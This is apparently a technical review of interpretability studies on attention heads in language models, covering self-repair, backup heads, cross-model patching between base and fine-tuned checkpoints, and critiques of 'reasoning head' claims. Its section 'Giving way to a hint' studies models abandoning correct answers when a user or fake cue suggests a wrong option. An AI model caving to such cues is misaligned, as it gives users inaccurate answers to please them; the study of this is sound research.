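"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" measured each attention layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer. It then removed the layer by resampling, which replaces the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much the score fell. The fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input they may need, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.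 Later attention layers sometimes contributed more than before, as layer 20 did when layer 18 was removed. Some late MLPs normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less after the attention layer was removed. Around the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for individual heads too, in several model families and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

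Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after ablation, the right token's score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and the factor shrinks by 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The rescaling makes up more than half of the head's effect, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, but they consider the figure a rough indication.

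In GPT-2 small, self-repair nearly hides the effect of removing the name mover heads described in the Mary and John example. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main ones in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

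Removing one head at a time can therefore understate the importance of both groups, because the backups replace missing name movers but contribute little while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on any score computed for one head at a time in the intact model. They instead remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose removal now does more harm than before. Given a random backup and a random other head, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the backups they found are specific to the name movers.

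Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues propose that the compensating component already opposes the main signal in the intact model, and that its opposition eases as the signal weakens. They tested this by weakening the signal in steps while four models judged statements true or false. A component that switches on should not respond until the signal falls past some threshold, and then its response should jump. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-task heads they could test responded roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

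The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and from components chosen because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so it may not carry over to long written solutions. On either account, removing one head alone can underestimate its importance. It can also mislead comparisons across training, because if removing a head does less harm after fine-tuning, the head may have become weaker or its backup may have become stronger.

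### Heads that everything needs

A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous too. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that particular abilities depend on. They removed random groups of heads about 100 times, rather than each head separately, and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the drop. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads that mattered most to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, lowered accuracy there by 40.6 points but lowered the average over four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point.

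These effects are specific, but Bair and colleagues obtained them after excluding what they call universal heads. Removing one of these, head 29 in layer 1, lowered the same model's scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. On GSM8K, the damaged model often repeated one sentence of its solution. On one coding benchmark, it answered every question with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. A researcher who measured only mathematics would have concluded that head 29 was the model's most important mathematics head.

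Random controls don't solve this problem, because removing a universal head does far more harm than removing a random one. The useful comparison is with components found for other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison for six tasks and five models. On most tasks, removing the task's circuit of heads and MLPs did more harm than removing an equal number of random components of the same types. But it lowered performance by only 0.7 points more than removing other tasks' circuits when they found the circuits with EAP-IG, and by 5.4 points more with another method. Much of the overlap between circuits was in MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs and three were heads, so the result is weaker evidence about attention heads than about circuits as a whole.

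A head that matters only for mathematics may still not be a reasoning head. Two heads account for most of the accuracy loss that Bair and colleagues measured on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B. According to earlier work they cite, one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Removing the five GSM8K heads did even more harm on plain arithmetic, where accuracy fell by 60.2 points. A model that cannot retrieve the numbers will fail a word problem even if it can work out which steps to take. Researchers could separate the two abilities by removing the same heads and testing the model on problems that require several steps of inference but no calculation.

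## Exchanging heads and attention patterns between the base and the fine-tuned model

Cross-model patching tests whether training changed what a head does, whereas ablation tests only whether a model depends on the head. The researcher runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same tokens and replaces one part of one model with its counterpart from the other. If the patched model's answer moves towards the other model's, the replaced part accounts for some of the difference that training made.

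Inserting a part of the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether that part is enough to produce the new behaviour. Inserting the base model's part into the fine-tuned model tests whether the new behaviour depends on the change. Both tests assume that the two models encode information in the same coordinates. Fine-tuning usually preserves these coordinates well enough because it starts from the base model's weights, but two separately pretrained models would not be compatible.

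### Output, attention pattern or weights

A head's output is AF in the base model and A′F′ after fine-tuning, where A is the attention pattern and F contains the tokens' transformed vectors. A researcher can exchange the whole output, only the pattern, or the weights that compute A and F.

| What the base receives | What the head then computes | What a shift in the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned output | A′F′ | Part of the difference passes through this head |
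| The fine-tuned pattern | A′F | Part of the difference lies in where the head attends |
| The fine-tuned weights | A new pattern and new vectors, from the base's own residual stream | Training wrote part of the difference into this head |

The name mover head from the Mary and John example shows why exchanging a head's output or attention pattern can give a different result from exchanging its weights. The head attended less to "Mary" because training had changed an earlier part of the model, not the head itself. Inserting the head's fine-tuned output or pattern into the base would make the base worse at the task, but inserting its fine-tuned weights would change nothing, because they are identical to the base's.

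### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why fine-tuning on arithmetic made a model better at tracking which object is in which box. Their prompts list seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and end with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14. Llama-7B scored 0.66, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both scored 0.82, although the arithmetic data contained no boxes.

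The researchers first identified the base model's circuit, which has 72 heads in four groups. One group collects information at the point where the text first mentions the queried box. A second works out the position of the right object in the list, and a third passes this position to the last token. The fourth group, the "value fetchers", uses the position to attend to the object and copy it. To confirm that these heads pass on a position, the researchers patched in outputs from a different list whose question was about the third box. The model then tended to name the third object in its own list.

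They tested the circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, while leaving all the MLPs in place. They also found a separate circuit of 175 heads in Goat-7B, and ran both circuits in all four models. The fourth model, Vicuna-7B, is Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations.

| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone | Goat-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
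| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.02 or less. The base model's 72 heads scored 0.73 inside Goat-7B, more than the whole base model. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened a circuit the base already had, but this accounts for only 7 of the 16 points gained, and the rest depends on other heads.

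Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also added components to the circuit. The two circuits do overlap, with 54 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit reappearing in the same group of Goat-7B's circuit, compared with about 4 expected by chance. I find the evidence for added components weaker. The search method has no natural cut-off, and the researchers started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for Goat-7B before pruning, so some of the difference in size was their choice. The larger circuit also scores 0.77 in the base model. The researchers suggest that averaging out the heads outside the circuit removed some that work against the right answer. If so, many of the "added" heads could already do the task in the base model.

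Cross-model patching then traced the improvement to two groups of heads. Inserting the outputs of the value fetchers from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the full fine-tuned level, and inserting the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially. The result for the position heads is more informative, because value fetchers write the answer almost directly into the final scores, so inserting their outputs comes close to inserting the answer itself. When only the position information comes from the fine-tuned model, the base model's own value fetchers still have to find the object, and they do so better than before.

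### A head that suppresses "quick"

In an informal experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, the strengthening of a head is visible in a single attention weight. The prompt asks the model to rephrase the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and ends just after "The", the first word of the new sentence. "Swift" is a good next word, and repeating "quick" is a failure. The lead of "swift" over "quick" was 7.37 in the tuned model and −1.02 in the base model.

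Head 31 of layer 30 gave "quick" an attention weight of 0.37 at the final "The" in the base model and 0.85 in the tuned model. The head lowers the score of the word it attends to, so stronger attention helps the model avoid repeating that word. Inserting the head's output from the tuned model into the base model closed about 20% of the gap between the two, more than three times as much as the next-best head.

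The patching confirmed that part of the improvement passes through this head. It did not confirm that the rise in attention from 0.37 to 0.85 is responsible, because the inserted output also contained the tuned model's vectors. Exchanging only the attention pattern would have separated the two. The patching effect was also smaller than the rise in the head's direct contribution to the lead of "swift", which was about 3.6, or 43% of the gap. The last layer or the final normalisation may have offset some of the inserted signal.

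Larger attention did not always help. One head in layer 13 increased its attention to a colon in the prompt from 0.24 to 0.55. For this head and three neighbours, inserting only the tuned values did more than inserting the whole output, which could mean that the base's attention patterns suited the task better. But the four heads share one set of value weights, so patching the values of one may have changed all four. The experiment covered one sentence structure and had no matched controls.

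### Heads that relay a change made elsewhere

A head's output can differ after fine-tuning because of weight changes elsewhere in the model. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared exchanging outputs with exchanging weights on six instruction-following tasks, such as answering entirely in capital letters. The main pair of models was Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version. The paper scored each exchange by how far it moved the base model's residual stream towards the direction that separates prompts with the instruction from the same prompts without it.

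On the capitals task, exchanging outputs selected heads in the middle layers, while exchanging weights mostly selected individual MLP neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the top-ranked heads sharply lowered performance, but inserting them into the base model restored much less of it than inserting the early neurons did. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons feed the 20 top-ranked heads and found that, on average, the weight exchange had selected about a third of those neurons.

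The important heads in the fine-tuned model attended much more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model. A heat map would therefore show a real change in heads that the model needs, but much of that change seems to come from training earlier neurons. One limitation is that the weight exchange for heads covered only the query and output matrices, because groups of heads in these models share their keys and values.

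Any exchange also creates a hybrid that no training produced, so a surprising effect can come from the mismatch between its parts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another to find where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had changed a model's judgement of whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. On a scale where 0 is chance, the base version of the open model Apertus scored 0.43 and the SFT version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from SFT and the other 24 from the base scored −0.50, worse than both parents. With only the first layer from SFT, it scored 0.73, better than both. Hybrids stayed close to their parents' range when judging the truth of simple statements, which training had barely affected. But the models were good at that task, and a small disturbance can reorder answers more easily when a model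 is close to chance.

### Giving way to a hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, exchanged both weights and attention patterns to explain why language models abandon correct answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, meaning added text that points to a wrong option without real evidence. The four types of cue were a remark by the user (such as "I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example showing the same question with a wrong label.

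A model caves when it answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued wrong option with it. The caving rate is the share of its correct uncued answers that switch this way. Susceptibility is how much the cue raises the probability of the cued option. If the probability of the cued option, B, rises from 0.10 to 0.30 but the right option still leads, susceptibility is 0.20 and the model has not caved. The researchers read the answer from the scores of the option letters at the last token of the prompt, so the model wrote no reasoning first. Instruction-tuned models caved at rates from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue.

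To find the responsible heads, the researchers replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how many answers returned to the right option. They then patched the eight most effective heads together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test cases had also been used to select the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, eight heads reversed only 44%, so the effect is spread across more heads in that model.

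The four types of cue rely mostly on the same heads. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads without using one type of cue, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that cue caused in the two models they tested.

### What weight copying ruled out

In plain text, on 173 questions, the Llama-3.1-8B base model caved on 75% and the instruction-tuned version on 58%, which doesn't fit the view, often stated, that chat models cave because of their alignment training. The chat template seems to support that view, since on 40 questions that both models answered correctly without a cue, the base never caved and the tuned version caved on 48%. But the base rarely answers correctly in this template, so it has few right answers to abandon.

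If training had built the behaviour into the cue-following heads, restoring their old weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base's query and output weights for six of the heads into the SFT version of Tulu 3, which also starts from Llama-3.1-8B. Caving, measured here as the share of all cued prompts that get the cued answer on a fixed set of questions, was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after. Copying a whole attention layer made no more difference. In Gemma-2-2b, similar copies lowered caving only from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

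To check that this null result did not come from a failure of the copying method, the researchers copied the first twelve layers of the SFT model into the base, which raised caving there from 21% to 90%. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised it to 57%. Copying weights can therefore change behavior, so the difference between the two models does not lie in the query and output weights of the six heads. Those heads may still behave differently after training, because a copied head takes its input from the residual stream of the model that receives it.

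Very little training is enough to make the heads affect the model's answers in the chat template. After LoRA fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, the Llama base model switched its answer in response to the cue on 86% to 94% of the prompts. Patching the eight heads found earlier in Llama's instruction-tuned version reversed 54% to 73% of these switches.

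### Swapping attention patterns between two training stages

Tulu 3 and the open OLMo 2 series both have a public checkpoint after DPO and another after the final RL stage. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the rises were significant after correction for multiple tests. On cues of graded strength, it rose by 0.075 in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and 0.074 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose RL stage changed its weights 45 times less than the smaller Tulu model's.

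To find out whether attention was responsible, Gupta and colleagues ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded their attention patterns. They then ran each checkpoint again with the other's patterns in six middle layers, for all heads and positions. Each checkpoint still computed everything else with its own weights. The result is a fraction

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own)

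where S is susceptibility and the donor is the checkpoint that supplies the patterns. Suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.30 and the RL checkpoint 0.38 (invented numbers). If the swap raises the DPO checkpoint to 0.35, M is 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63.

For suggested-answer cues, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo. Exchanging only the attention patterns of six layers therefore moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct, so the swap had not simply damaged the models. The samples were small (57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo), but every confidence interval excluded zero.

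The first control test failed for Tulu. The researchers had decided in advance that the six layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control. A control could be any set of layers that excluded those six and the layers with reader heads, which are heads whose strongest attention from the last token usually falls on the letter of the cued option. Two random control sets included layer 17, which contains an important cue-following head of another kind, and they moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, about as much as the six layers did.

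For a second set of controls, Gupta and colleagues also excluded layer 17 and drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model series. In both directions, all 80 results were below 0.3 in absolute value. They decided to exclude layer 17 before running these controls, but after seeing in the first set, on the same questions, that it mattered. The second set therefore supports a claim about a region of the network that includes layer 17, rather than about six particular layers.

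The overlap between the two effects makes sense if both belong to one pathway. Swapping layer 17 alone gave M values of 0.68 and 0.64. Swapping it together with the six earlier layers gave 0.88 and 0.89, far less than the sum of the separate effects. Layer 17 takes the earlier layers' output as input, so its pattern probably contains much of the same change. On two types of cue not used to find the heads, the swap moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in the three cases with a measurable difference. Three of 48 control results on these cues reached 0.3, and the largest was 0.47.

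The researchers also exchanged queries, keys and values separately in the six layers. Exchanging queries moved the most, 0.54 to 0.57 of the difference in OLMo and 0.46 to 0.50 in Tulu, so much of the change lies in what the tokens' queries match. In Tulu, exchanging values moved 0.33 to 0.38, although the researchers had expected less than 0.3. They list this among thirteen rules or expectations, set in advance, that the results did not meet.

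### Attention to the cued letter

On cues of graded strength, the share of questions on which a reader head attends most to the cued letter rose by about 5 percentage points in Tulu and 6 in OLMo between the DPO and RL checkpoints, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison would have pointed to the reader heads. But Gupta and colleagues warn that this measure partly reflects the answer the model has already chosen, because the cued letter also appears in the list of options and a head may attend to it because the model is about to pick it. Even in prompts with no cue, the readers attended most to that letter on 22% to 47% of the questions that the model answered with it, and on only 4% of those it answered correctly. The researchers therefore treat the measure as descriptive and base their causal claims on the interventions.

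Reader attention increases similarly in Tulu and OLMo, but the interventions show that the increase has different consequences. The reader heads would have been misleading in Tulu, where swapping the attention patterns of the three layers that contain them moved susceptibility away from the donor, with M at −0.29 and −0.27. In OLMo, the same swap moved susceptibility about halfway towards the donor.

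In the swap of the six middle layers, a change in attention explains a change in behaviour, but that behaviour is giving way to a hint, not reasoning. Gemma-2-2b followed even a cue that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", picking the suggested option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a cue. Weakening attention to the cue tenfold in every layer removed 75% of the increase in giving way caused by a plain suggestion, and 76% of the increase in accuracy caused by a correct one, so this attention carries the suggestion whether it is right or wrong.

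Writing out the reasoning first lowered the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's rate of caving from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, where it could work out the answer from the question, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. The pattern swap covered only answers given immediately, so it doesn't show whether the RL stage changed how the model reasons when it writes out its steps.

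## Claims that fine-tuning creates reasoning heads

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Yein Park, Minbyul Jeong and Jaewoo Kang make the most direct claim that fine-tuning creates attention heads for reasoning. They built a circuit for each model with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges in each circuit, then discarded the weaker of these. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the fine-tuned model's circuit but not in the base model's.

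The main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which its developers had already trained on mathematics. Its circuit on AIME problems contained 56 of its 336 heads. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept about two thirds of these and added 32. SFT on long worked solutions added 34, and GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems.

The researchers also rebuilt the circuit every 100 training steps. Under SFT, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the model's reward. Park and colleagues conclude that distillation and SFT steadily add stable reasoning heads, while GRPO adds and removes heads, keeping those that improve reward. SFT also added many lasting heads in a small Llama model, though in different layers.

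Zeroing about ten of the SFT heads drove scores almost to zero. The researchers describe the heads they found as negligible in the base model but critical after training. They contrast this with the entity-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues, in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing heads. If their description is right, training gave the model a new mechanism.

### A contrast between two openings

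For the fine-tuned models, the clean text in EAP-IG was a problem followed by an opening typical of reasoning models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The corrupted text had an opening typical of the base model, such as "To determine". For the base model, the researchers swapped the two texts.

The problem comes before the opening, so a model that processes text from left to right computes the same thing for it in both runs. An edge's score depends on the difference between the runs, so these computations cancel out. Suppose one head copies the number 12 from the problem and writes a signal of 3 after either opening, while another head responds to the word "Okay" and writes 2 in one run and 0.5 in the other. If the gradient is 1 for both, the first head scores 0 and the second scores 1.5, even though the model can't solve the problem without the 12.

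The circuit may therefore track the style of the opening more than the mathematics. The paper lists head 8 of layer 0 among the new heads for SFT and for both GRPO runs, which fits this interpretation. A head in the first layer receives only the tokens themselves, so it can react to particular words but not to an intermediate result. It could still supply information that later layers use in reasoning.

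Style and reasoning are not entirely separate. Starting with "Okay, so" may put a model into a mode where it writes longer, better solutions, and a head that triggers this mode would improve the answers. But that head would act as a switch, like the one Zhu and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B, and the reasoning would happen elsewhere in the model.

Park and colleagues cite a similar warning from George Ma and colleagues (2026), who cautioned that many "reasoning features" found by sparse autoencoders may reflect the vocabulary and phrasing of written reasoning, not the reasoning itself. Researchers had found these features by contrasting two kinds of text. Park and colleagues treat this as a caution about features, but they also selected their heads by contrast. They could test the concern by keeping the opening fixed and changing a number in the problem, which would identify heads that carry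 the number. They could also put the same two openings after questions that require no reasoning. If this selected the same heads, those heads would be tracking the opening.

The definition of emergence adds a further difficulty, because it depends on a cut-off. A head just below the cut-off in the base model and just above it after training counts as new. As a check, the researchers also computed a continuous measure of change,

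E = (I_post − I_pre) / (I_post + I_pre + ε)

where I is a head's share of the total importance in each model and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This measure is relative, so a head whose share rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003 scores about 0.5, the same as one that rises from 0.01 to 0.03. A head that is missing from the base circuit scores close to 1 however small its share is after training. Given how unstable Méloux and colleagues found such circuits to be, it would help to know how many heads "emerge" between two circuits of the same base model, built from different sampled answers. The paper has no such comparison. Without it, the comings and goings of heads during GRPO could partly be noise around the cut-off.

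### Removing the emergent heads

The researchers removed the emergent heads from the distilled models by setting their outputs to zero, usually five to ten heads at a time. For comparison, they also removed heads found only in the base model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows percent accuracy on two years of AIME, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on AMC, an easier mathematics competition.

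| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, base-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, base-model heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
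| 7B, TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem. The drop on AIME 2025 is three problems. Removing the base-model heads lowered the score by only one problem over the two years, a difference in the direction the claim predicts. But on GPQA and AMC, removing the base-model heads did more harm. Although these heads had dropped out of the circuit after distillation, removing them lowered the AMC score by 13.2 points, compared with 7.2 for the heads that had joined it. Whether a head is in the circuit is therefore a poor guide to whether the distilled model needs it.

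In the 7B model, removing either the reasoning heads or the base-model heads raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems, and removing the TriviaQA heads raised it by three. The most likely explanations are that none of these groups matters much in the larger model, or that scores on 30 problems vary this much by chance. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads may confuse the model. None of these explanations supports the idea that the reasoning heads do the model's reasoning.

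The researchers also removed the reasoning heads from the undistilled 1.5B base model, where they should matter little if fine-tuning created them. On AIME 2024 and GPQA, the base model's scores fell by 4.3 and 1.9 points, about as much as the distilled model's (3.4 and 1.5). On AIME 2025 and AMC, the distilled model's scores fell much more, by 10.0 and 7.2 points compared with 0.2 and 2.9 for the base model. These last two results favour the claim, although the base model scored only 4.7% on AIME 2025, so its score could not have fallen far.

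None of these experiments includes randomly chosen heads as a control. The closest is a small pilot in the appendix, which compared five reasoning heads with five base-model heads in the distilled 1.5B model, replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. Removing either group lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. Park and colleagues concluded that this method distinguished poorly between groups of heads, because it is hard to find a suitable average for long and varied solutions, and used zero ablation instead. Finding a suitable average is hard, but the pilot may also have found no difference because there was none. Zero ablation can also do extra harm, so a larger difference between groups isn't necessarily more accurate.

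### The collapse to zero

Removing the SFT heads cut accuracy from 13.3% to 0 on AIME 2024, from 38.5% to 0.05% on AMC and from 56.0% to 0.1% on MATH, but this may not show that SFT created them. The paper's table of these results names Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the model, and the scores without ablation are those of the base model before SFT. If the researchers removed the heads from the base model, the heads were already indispensable before training, so SFT can't have created them.

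The running text can also be read as saying that the heads were removed from the SFT checkpoints. In that case, the table lacks the relevant baseline, which is the score of each intact checkpoint. A collapse on every benchmark would not identify the SFT heads as reasoning heads, because it would resemble the effect of removing the TriviaQA heads from the distilled 1.5B model or the "universal" heads that Bair and colleagues found.

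The researchers also scaled heads up and down in the base model. Multiplying the output of the SFT heads by 1.3 raised the MATH score from 56.0 to 58.2 but lowered AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 0. For heads that emerged when GRPO trained the model on GSM8K, the results were stranger:

| GRPO heads in the base model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Multiplied by 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
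| Halved | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |

If these heads supported the reasoning that AIME requires, the model should solve more AIME problems when they are strengthened and fewer when they are weakened. Instead, it solved three fewer after either change, and its MATH score rose both times. The researchers interpret the effect of halving as a sign that many of the heads serve AIME-style problems, but the result of amplifying them contradicts that.

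### More heads and worse answers

SFT added 34 heads to the circuit, but the researchers report that the model got more problems newly wrong than newly right. For example, the base model correctly answered 540 on an AIME problem that asks for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. An SFT checkpoint also reached 540, but then it wrote "But wait, hold on", rechecked its work as a careful reasoner would, and changed its answer to 286.

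Park and colleagues found no heads specific to the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B, although the model scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 with thinking and 30.0% without. The model's circuit without thinking contained many more heads than its circuit with thinking. Removing some of the heads found only in the larger circuit raised the AIME 2024 score without thinking from 30.0% to 36.6% but lowered the AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%.

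The researchers interpret the extra heads as compensation for the missing reasoning, but they interpret extra heads after SFT as new reasoning ability. Both interpretations could be right, but then counting the heads in a circuit isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, and evidence other than the circuit is needed.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have checked their method only on Qwen models and one Llama model, that their circuits depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and that a single head may have several unrelated functions. These cautions concern how far the results generalise, but the problems with the contrast and the missing controls affect even the results on the models they studied.

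### Heads labelled by skill

Other researchers have looked for reasoning heads without comparing a model before and after training. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) assigned heads to eight "cognitive functions", including retrieval, calculation and logical reasoning. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to split reasoning questions into subquestions, each labelled with one function, and human annotators checked the results. After this check, 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions remained.

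The researchers ran six models on the subquestions and recorded each head's output at five important tokens of the answer. They then trained a small classifier to identify each subquestion's function from these outputs. A head counts as a calculation head, for example, if its output contributes strongly to the classifier's choice of "calculation". This shows that the head's output carries information about the type of question, but it doesn't show that the head does the calculating. Answers to calculation questions usually contain digits, so a head that only reacts to digits could also be labeled a calculation head.

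To test whether the heads mattered, Ma and colleagues nearly silenced them and compared the effect with silencing an equal number of random heads. They counted an answer as unaffected if it stayed similar enough to the model's original answer. Silencing the retrieval heads left 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to retrieval questions unaffected, compared with 85% for random heads. Silencing the logic heads left 5% of its answers to logic questions unaffected, compared with 55% for random heads.

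The evidence is less consistent for calculation. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing the calculation heads left 80% of answers unaffected, against 70% for random heads, so the random heads mattered more. Silencing the logic heads of Qwen3-8B did no more harm than silencing random ones (22% against 20%), although it did more harm in the other five models. The heads are also less specialised than their labels suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the retrieval heads left 33% of answers to knowledge-recall questions unaffected and silencing the recall heads left 38%, although the recall heads mattered more on a second measure of similarity.

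The researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on 100 whole problems from GSM8K. Silencing the calculation heads lowered its score from 94 to 34, but this test had no random control. On a separate algebra problem, the model with these heads silenced still planned correctly to eliminate a variable, but calculated 27 × 4 as 100. This suggests that the heads support arithmetic more than planning, as the GSM8K heads that Bair and colleagues found seemed to do. When the researchers strengthened the calculation heads instead, the model solved at most two more problems in 100.

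### Different tasks and similar head rankings

If RL on mathematics built heads for mathematical reasoning, one might expect it to act on different heads than RL on other tasks. In *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked the heads of two Qwen3 models for mathematics, instruction following and coding. The ranking used the size of each head's gradient before training, which measures how strongly training would initially push on the head's weights.

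The distance between two rankings is one minus their rank correlation, so identical rankings have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones have an expected distance of 1. The distance was 0.044 to 0.121 between different tasks and 0.025 to 0.067 between separate samples of problems from the same task. The rankings are therefore nearly the same for all three tasks, with a small part specific to each.

Two rankings can correlate highly over all heads and still differ at the top. If ten of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads moved from the middle of the ranking to the first ten places, the distance between the rankings would be only about 0.013. These results are therefore compatible with a handful of heads specific to mathematics, but harder to reconcile with a general reorganisation around mathematical reasoning.

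Shi and colleagues then trained only half of the heads at a time, chosen at random or from the top or bottom of the ranking by gradient size. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from 42.4% to 56.9% with the top half, 53.3% with a random half and 50.8% with the bottom half. Training the heads with the smallest gradients therefore gave more than half the gain of training those with the largest. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the random half did better than the top half (38.6% against 36.7%).

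In a further experiment, the researchers trained half of Qwen3-4B's heads on mathematics and then the other half on following instructions. Resetting the first half to its original weights lowered the mathematics score by 17.4 points, while performance was roughly unchanged on the instruction problems most like the training data. The mathematics gain was therefore in the heads trained on mathematics, but the earlier experiment shows that other heads could have acquired much of the same gain. A gain can depend on particular heads even if they were not suited to reasoning, because training may have put it there. The models were small and the experiments did not involve long written reasoning, so RL on harder problems might be more selective.

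### Attention that follows a solution

Some studies identify reasoning from the order in which a model attends to information, an idea that predates current reasoning models. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, represented a solution as a tree, with the relevant facts as leaves and each conclusion above the facts it depends on. They then tried to recover the tree from the model's attention.

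In one task, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The researchers represented the reasoning as a tree, with the k smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as the root. They averaged the attention weights over the heads in each layer and kept only the attention from the last token. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these weights which numbers belonged to the tree and which was the root. They scaled its score so that 0 meant no better than with a randomly initialised model and 100 meant perfect.

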